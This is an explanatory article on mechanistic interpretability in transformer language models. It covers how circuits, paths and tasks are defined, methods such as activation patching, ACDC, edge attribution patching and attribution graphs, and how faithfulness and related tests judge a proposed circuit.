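# Task-specific circuits and how they compose knowledge in large language models

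## What are a circuit, a task and a path in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A circuit is a small part of that network's computation that accounts for how the network does one task, such as naming the capital of a country. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how a trained network gets from its input to its output, step by step. They have described circuits for many narrow tasks. It is less clear whether a model answers a question that needs several facts by combining the circuits for the individual facts, and whether information then takes a longer path through the network. The answers depend on what counts as a circuit, a task and a path, and researchers do not all use these terms the same way.

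### From tokens to logits

Almost all large language models are transformers. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, then transforms these vectors.

Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The second stage is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which has thousands of neurons and transforms each position separately. In the simplest design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the block's input, applies a nonlinear function, and contributes the result to the block's output.

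*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most later work uses. Heads and MLP blocks add to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. The running sum, called the residual stream, equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, which are used to choose the next token.

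This additive picture is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what it leaves out, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part takes its input. The paper still uses the picture because so many parts contribute to one common sum.

### The model as a graph

We can draw the model as a graph because the input to a later part is a sum of earlier outputs, and each term of the sum can have its own arrow. For example, a model might have two layers, each with one head and one MLP block. The embedding is e, the two heads add a₁ and a₂, and the two MLP blocks add m₁ and m₂.

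| Node | Its input | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | e | 1 |
| MLP 1 | e + a₁ | 2 |
| Head 2 | e + a₁ + m₁ | 3 |
| MLP 2 | e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ | 4 |
| Output | e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ | 5 |

The parts are the nodes. An edge is one part's direct contribution to another part's input, and it can skip layers. For example, head 1 has an edge directly to the output. There are 15 edges in total, the same number that *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives for its two-layer transformer.

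The only further rule for real models is that heads in the same layer have no edges between them, because they run in parallel. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states this rule for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model's graph has 158 nodes, including the input and output, and 11,611 edges. Each head has three inputs. Its query and key determine which positions it draws on, and its value determines what it brings over. Counting a separate edge to each input raises the total to about 32,000, the figure in Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

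A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. It is usually tiny. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges for a task that involves comparing years. Definitions differ on what the subgraph must do to account for the behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) requires it to be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, while *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a set margin. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest one. Two groups can therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making a mistake.

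The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models made only of attention layers, is an example of such a subgraph. Suppose the prompt is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", with "Dursley" split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". A head in the first layer adds to each position a trace of the token just before it, so the position of "ley" carries a trace of "Durs". The current token, at the end of the prompt, is "Durs" again. A head in the second layer attends mostly to positions that carry a trace of the current token, here the position of "ley", and raises the logit of "ley". The circuit has two heads and a few edges, and it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

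### Routes and their length

A path is one route along the edges from input to output, and its length is the number of parts it passes through. One circuit can contain paths of different lengths. In the induction circuit, the information about where to attend passes through both heads (length 2), while the information about what to copy passes only through the second-layer head (length 1).

In the two-layer model, a route can use or skip each of the four parts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 routes.

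| Length | Routes | Parts used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none: the embedding goes straight to the output |
| 1 | 4 | any one of the four parts |
| 2 | 6 | any two, in order |
| 3 | 4 | any three, in order |
| 4 | 1 | all four |

Even the path of length 0 can reflect which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted these routes in image-recognition networks, which have the same additive structure. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes, and most pass through about half the blocks. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks. That network has 110 layers, but most of the training signal came through shorter routes, 10 to 34 layers deep.

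A route in the graph is best understood as a channel along which information can flow. In a model with MLP blocks, the output is not a sum of separate amounts from the 16 routes. For example, a neuron that outputs only the excess of its input over 1 might receive 0.6 from the embedding and 0.6 from a head. Together they give 1.2, so the neuron outputs 0.2. Either input alone would produce nothing, so there is no fair way to split the 0.2 between the two routes. Elhage and colleagues could write the logits as an exact sum over routes only for models without MLP blocks, and only with the attention weights held fixed. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion for networks with nonlinear blocks. The number of terms also grows as 2ⁿ, but a term for two blocks involves the later block's response to a small change in its input, and terms for more blocks are much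 harder to interpret.

Path length also depends on granularity, the size of the parts treated as nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models at two granularities. The models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single MLP neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so other researchers use features as nodes instead. Features are directions in the model's activations that a second, sparse network learns to pick out, and they often have a readable meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about a variable the model uses.

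The choice of granularity can change a measured path length considerably, so a length means little unless the granularity is stated. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew graphs of features for single prompts and computed an average path length, weighting each path by the product of its edge strengths. They count edges, so a length is one more than the number of parts in between. For one prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average was 3.7 when each feature could contribute to only one layer and 2.3 when a feature could contribute to many. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features collapsed into features of layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may hide steps that the underlying model takes.

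### Tasks, facts and hops

In practice, researchers define a task with a dataset rather than a verbal description such as "compare two years". In the usual method, described by Conmy and colleagues, the researcher collects prompts that bring out the behaviour and matching contrast prompts that do not, then chooses a metric. For the year comparison, a typical prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The contrast prompts favour no particular two-digit ending, and the metric is the probability of the completions above 17 minus the probability of the rest.

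The contrast prompts matter as much as the main ones, because an experiment can reveal only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that process the landmark and recall its location. Comparing it with an Italian translation reveals the parts that track the language, but may miss the parts that recall facts, since both prompts need them. The result also holds only for prompts like those in the dataset, so whether two tasks share a circuit depends partly on how broadly researchers define the two datasets.

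The basic unit of knowledge is a fact with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turn the fact (France, official language, French) into the prompt "The official language of France is" and test whether the model completes it with "French". All facts with the same relation can form one task.

A hop is one lookup of a fact in a question that chains several. "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" takes two hops, (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity. The facts can also be given in the prompt, as in the short family stories used in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth,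 so Elizabeth must be Michael's daughter. The paper's main tests go up to ten hops. Hops describe the structure of the question, not how a model answers it. A model trained on text that often mentions Dallas and Austin together could answer "Austin" without representing Texas.

### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

To learn whether a part matters, researchers remove its contribution, which is called ablation, and observe how the output changes. They replace the part's value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another prompt. Zero is a crude choice because it does not inherently mean "no information" to the rest of the network. Researchers can also ablate a single edge, as Yao and colleagues do, by removing one part's contribution from the input of one later part but nowhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda add that if ablating a part on the Colosseum prompt does damage,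 the part may handle English, statements of fact, or this landmark, and the damage alone does not show which.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

1. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in". The logits are 15 for Paris and 11 for Rome, a difference of +4.
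2. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The logits are 10 for Paris and 14 for Rome, a difference of −4.
3. The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the output of one MLP block copied from the clean run. Paris now gets 13 and Rome 11, a difference of +2.

The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes, which here is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75. If patching an attention head moved the difference only to −3.6, that head would score 0.05. The MLP block evidently carries much of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

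The experiment can also be run in reverse, by copying corrupted values into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this tests something different. Suppose a part C responds only when A and B are both correct. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts that the answer depends on. A variant called path patching sends the copied value to only one later part, which separates A's direct effect on the output from its effect through B.

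The results also depend on the method of corruption. Zhang and Nanda tested both swapping the landmark for another and adding random noise to its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the MLP layers near layer 16 stand out as the place of factual recall, with a peak two to five times as high as with swapping. They recommend swapping because they suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

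The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, without changing the model. Curth and colleagues point out that this assumes all remaining layers add zero. If "Texas" ranked high in the middle layers on the Dallas question, and "Austin" only later, that would suggest two lookups in sequence, but one would have to patch to show that the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin". A garbled reading also does not prove that the information is absent. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent features differently even where the lens seems to work.

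### Layers, paths and written reasoning

"Depth" can refer to the number of layers a model has, the length of the path it uses on a prompt, or the length of the reasoning it writes out. The number of layers is fixed by the architecture. GPT-3 runs all 96 for every token it produces, even when the token is easy to predict. Each layer has one attention block and one MLP block, so a path can go through at most 192 blocks in a single forward pass. The paths that matter for a given answer may be far shorter.

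When a model reasons in writing, each token it writes becomes part of its input, and all the layers run again. An answer that follows 50 tokens of working therefore takes 51 passes, and a result from the last layer of one pass can re-enter the first layer of the next as a written token. Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, thus gives it more sequential computation than its layers allow in one pass. Latent reasoning must happen inside the network, with no steps written down. To isolate it, Curth and colleagues make the family relation in each story a single token that the model must predict immediately, so the reasoning happens in one pass.

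## How do researchers find the circuit for a task?

Researchers found the first detailed circuits by running patching experiments by hand, using each result to decide where to look next. This gives a good account of what each part does but takes a lot of work, even for a narrow task in a small model. Later methods automate the search, and most gain speed by estimating effects instead of measuring them.

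### A circuit found by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model ranks the correct name above the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average. A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

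| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | leave a trace of "John" there |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | find the same position through the trace |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | the last word | bring that position over and turn the name movers away from "John" |
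| Name movers | the last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | the last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | the last word | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For each sentence, they made a contrast sentence with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They then used path patching to replace what one head sent to the logits with its value from the contrast sentence. The replaced value could pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads, so the experiment measured only the head's direct effect. For three heads, the replacement caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads, the name movers, attend strongly to "Mary" and copy names in general. Given the vector for a name, each of them puts that name among its top five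 output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching what each earlier head sent to the name movers' queries. Four heads had the largest effects, and patching all four moved attention back towards "John". These S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so an earlier part of the model must have written useful information there. Patching what earlier heads sent to the S-inhibition heads' values traced this information to the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, which mostly pass on a position. Changing the position signal in their outputs reduced the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the name but not the position had less than 8 percent of that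 effect.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads, the backup name movers, then copied the name. This matters for every method below, since an experiment that removes one part at a time can miss parts that replace each other.

The 26 heads alone keep 87 percent of the full logit difference. If the circuit works by discarding repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The account leaves out the MLP blocks. The model cannot do the task without those after the first layer, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what they contribute.

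### Testing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much a patch changes the model's output probabilities. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
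2. Go through the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace the value it carries with its value on the contrast prompt. Measure the divergence between the resulting output and the full model's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.030. The algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.034, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.050. It compares each removal with the current, already reduced graph, so small increases can add up. A hundred removals that each add 0.004 would bring the divergence to 0.43. The order in which the algorithm tests edges matters too. If two edges do the same job, it may remove the first one it tests and then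 have to keep the other. The resulting circuit would work but include only one of the two redundant edges. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the result.

On the year-comparison task, ACDC recovered all five types of component that earlier manual work had described, and it kept only edges that this work had also found. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers with a known algorithm, where it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced values with zero but did poorly with contrast prompts. ACDC also takes a lot of compute because each edge needs its own run over the prompts, which means about 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small and far more for a larger model.

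### Estimating all the edges at once

A gradient can stand in for most of those runs. It gives the rate at which a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, changes when some internal value changes slightly. One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, gives the gradients for the whole network. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from part u to part v is

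score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the main prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the contrast prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. If the output changes by 3 and the loss rises by 0.2 per unit, the estimated change in loss is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested EAP on three tasks with known circuits. EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of them. Its scores were nevertheless poor estimates of the true patching effects, explaining only 27 percent of the variance on the one task where Syed and colleagues checked. Rough scores may be enough to separate the few edges that matter from the thousands that do not. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges worked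 better than EAP alone.

EAP became the basis of a common workflow, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Researchers score each edge on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80 percent. Averaging assumes that the model handles all the prompts the same way.

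The gradient can also fail completely where the loss is flat. For example, suppose f(z) = min(z, 1) and corrupting an edge moves z from 2 to 0.

- The true effect is f(0) − f(2) = 0 − 1 = −1.
- At z = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The edge appears not to matter.
- On the way from 2 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

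Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, built this averaging into EAP. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), runs the model on m blends of the two prompts' embeddings, e and e′:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which in the example above would mean sampling the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The average slope is then 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8, which is close. The match is looser in a real network, because the method blends the prompts' embeddings and the value on a given edge may not move in a straight line between its two endpoints. They found that EAP-IG's scores correlate better with the true patching effects than EAP's do, and that EAP-IG does better on the few most important edges, though its errors are not consistently smaller.

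EAP and EAP-IG can produce different circuits. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it included 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained once they removed the dead ends. EAP had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the agreement circuit needs, while EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while a circuit based on real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

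### Learning which edges to keep

All of these scores treat each edge separately, although ACDC at least takes earlier removals into account. A learned mask deals with the edges together. *Subnetwork Probing*, an earlier method that Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuits, learns a mask over parts of the model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every edge its own number m between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay frozen, and the input to each part becomes a sum of terms of the form

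m · (value on the main prompt) + (1 − m) · (value on the contrast prompt)

Training adjusts the masks to minimise a loss with two jobs:

loss = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The first term keeps the output close to the full model's. In the others, s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share. Training also raises the weights λ₁ and λ₂ while the circuit is still too large, which increases the pressure to shrink it. A count of edges changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method draws each mask from a "hard concrete" distribution, which often gives exactly 0 or 1 but still varies smoothly with its parameters. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 sets every mask to 0 or 1.

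*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a different loss to learn masks over the nodes of models trained to have mostly zero weights. The loss is the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. It favours a subgraph that gets the right answers, whether or not the full model does, while the KL term favours one that also reproduces the full model's mistakes. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient did, at every level of performance tested.

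Masks must be trained separately for each task, and some versions need a lot of memory. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reduces the work by using EAP to discard low-scoring edges before training. The cut cannot be too strict, because EAP gives low scores to some parts that matter in combination, such as the S-inhibition heads.

### Graphs of features for a single prompt

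The methods so far usually treat heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, so the resulting circuit shows which components matter but little about what they compute. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with features and drew an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP blocks. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the imitation ŷ_ℓ is the sum of what active features at layers 1 to ℓ contribute. Training minimises

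Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where y_ℓ is the true MLP output, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is the vector of weights through which it contributes to later layers. The first term penalises bad imitation. Since tanh levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active features, so training favours explanations that use few of them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features.

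Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases tested. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version for each prompt. If an MLP block outputs 5 in some direction and the features account for 4.2, an error node supplies the other 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scaling factors at their values for that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute it differently. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so the computation behind them stays unexplained.

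With all this fixed, the effect of one feature on the next is linear. An edge's weight is the activation of the source feature times a constant for that prompt, and a feature's input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. If those weights are 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 3.0. The full graph may have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

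To make the graph readable, researchers group features with a similar role into supernodes. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this task. The graph then shows a path from each of the three words through its initial letter to "DAG". To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of a supernode in the real model. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

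The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. The graph cannot show this effect because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

### Neurons instead of features

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the result only approximates the layer it replaces. Researchers accepted this because they thought circuits made of neurons would be too large and too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neuron circuits looked too large largely because of how earlier comparisons were set up.

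Those comparisons used the output of an MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of individual neurons, before the mixing. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass and treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on that prompt. For min(z, 1) at z = 2, the output is half the input, so the factor is 0.5. RelP then estimates the effect of setting z to 0 as −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. The method is still an approximation, because for a move from 2 to 1 it would estimate −0.5, when the true effect is 0.

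With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness on the agreement task. This is on a par with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Using neurons requires no such training and leaves no error node. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the steps of the Dallas question. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that also found sparse neuron computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

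Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret without grouping them.

### Automatic grouping and labelling

Grouping by hand can take one or two hours per graph. Two systems from 2026 automate it in different ways. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do on a set of prompts. Each neuron gets two profiles. The input profile records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of their input-profile similarity and their output-profile similarity, with negative values counted as zero. If the input profiles have a similarity of 0.9 and the output profiles 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps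 apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions.

One language model then writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from the description alone. On questions about state capitals, predictions from these automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input profiles and 0.81 with the true output profiles. Predictions from human-written descriptions had correlations of 0.78 and 0.65. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

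Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from examples of text that activates it, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. The sorting ignores the graph's edges, layers and token positions. The process costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones. On two-step questions about capitals, the system found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

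### Results on benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the first large comparison of methods for finding circuits. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, and it is higher when a method finds parts that help with the task. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above one from outside the circuit.

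| Method | Distance: IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Distance: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.49 | too slow | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | too much memory | 0.74 |

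EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. The weak result for real patching is surprising, since the other scores are supposed to approximate it. Real patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it, which may partly explain the result. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The distance score gives most of its weight to large circuits. It averages over the share of edges kept, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges account for 80 percent of it. Most published circuits are far smaller, so a distance of 0.01 is weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits. The last column of the table also ranks the methods differently, with plain EAP slightly ahead of the version that won overall.

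Progress since then has been incremental. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that the most effective additions in a competition on the same benchmark were combining several methods and filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. In February, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduced a different approach that scored about the same as EAP and EAP-IG. By July, EAP-IG was still the recommended default in the software package *CircuitKIT* (2026), which listed RelP as a research option. The older methods remain the usual points of comparison. In October, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask, giving each the same 100 prompts and at most 30 minutes per run.

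### Cost, causal evidence and what stays fixed

| Method | Main cost | What it fixes or approximates | Measures effects in the real model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching by hand | many runs and much human work | other heads, when testing a direct effect | yes |
| ACDC | one run per edge | removed edges stay at contrast values | yes, one removal after another |
| EAP | two forward passes, one backward | treats the model as linear near the main prompt | no |
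| EAP-IG | about five times EAP | averages the slope over blended prompts | no |
| Learned mask | a training run per task | edges can be partly on during training | yes, for the circuit as a whole |
| Attribution graph | training a transcoder, then one graph per prompt | attention patterns, normalisation, errors | only in follow-up tests |
| Neuron tracing with RelP | one backward pass to score the neurons | attention patterns, normalisation, neurons' nonlinearities | only in follow-up tests |

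The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs takes one pass per step, while the version that blends activations takes one pass per step for each layer. With five steps on a 32-layer model, that is 5 passes compared with 160.

A gradient score is best treated as a guess about which parts of the model matter. Researchers can check the guess by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit, which takes little compute once they have a candidate. Patching an edge directly gives stronger evidence about it, but only for the chosen contrast prompts and for one state of the rest of the model. The backup name movers, for example, matter much more when the main name movers are ablated.

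For tracing a chain of reasoning, the most important difference between these methods is probably how they treat attention. Path patching, ACDC and EAP can follow effects on a head's queries and keys, which can help explain why the head attends to one word rather than another. Attribution graphs and RelP treat the attention pattern as fixed. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention could show "Mary" flowing to the output but would miss the steps that selected "Mary" over "John".

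## How can one tell whether a circuit explains a task?

The usual test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. A high score is good evidence that the circuit can do the task on the prompts tested, but weaker evidence that the intact model relies on this circuit alone or that a second search would find the same one.

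### Faithfulness

Let m be the average of some metric over the prompts, usually the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. Rai and colleagues use the common formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the value with only the circuit intact, m(full) is the value for the whole model, and m(∅) is the value with every part ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, which falls to −1 when all parts take their values from the contrast prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 then has a score of (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8.

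A circuit that reaches 5 scores 1.2. This can happen when the circuit omits parts that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI task. The circuit then does the task better than the full model, so it describes the model less accurately than a circuit that scores 1. A circuit that reaches −2 scores −0.2, which means it does worse than a model with everything ablated.

The average can hide large differences between prompts. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, a circuit that gets 8 on half of them and 0 on the rest has a faithfulness of 1.

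The score also depends on which edges stay intact during the test. A search may select only one of a head's outgoing edges, but most studies keep all of them when they test the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested circuits both ways in five Pythia models. Keeping the unselected edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Necessity, completeness and minimality

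Faithfulness measures sufficiency, which is whether the circuit can do the task when everything else is ablated. Three other properties matter as well.

- **Necessity:** the model fails at the task when the circuit is ablated.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes every part that contributes, even parts that matter only when others are missing. In Wang and colleagues' version of the test, ablating any set of the circuit's parts should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model.
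- **Minimality:** no part can go without a loss of faithfulness. In practice, researchers often just report the share of edges kept.

There are too many sets of parts to check completeness fully, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, follow other recent work and ablate the whole circuit instead. That is a test of necessity. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put it on the same scale as faithfulness and call it "kill":

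kill = (m(full) − m(full without C)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

These tests can disagree. Suppose a model has two redundant parts, A and B, and the logit difference is 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does.

| Test | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Kill | 0, because B still gives the answer | 1 |
| Completeness: ablate A | circuit falls to 0, model stays at 4 | circuit and model both stay at 4 |
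| Minimality | passes | fails, because B can go |

No circuit passes all four tests here. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would return only A or only B and would not reveal the other.

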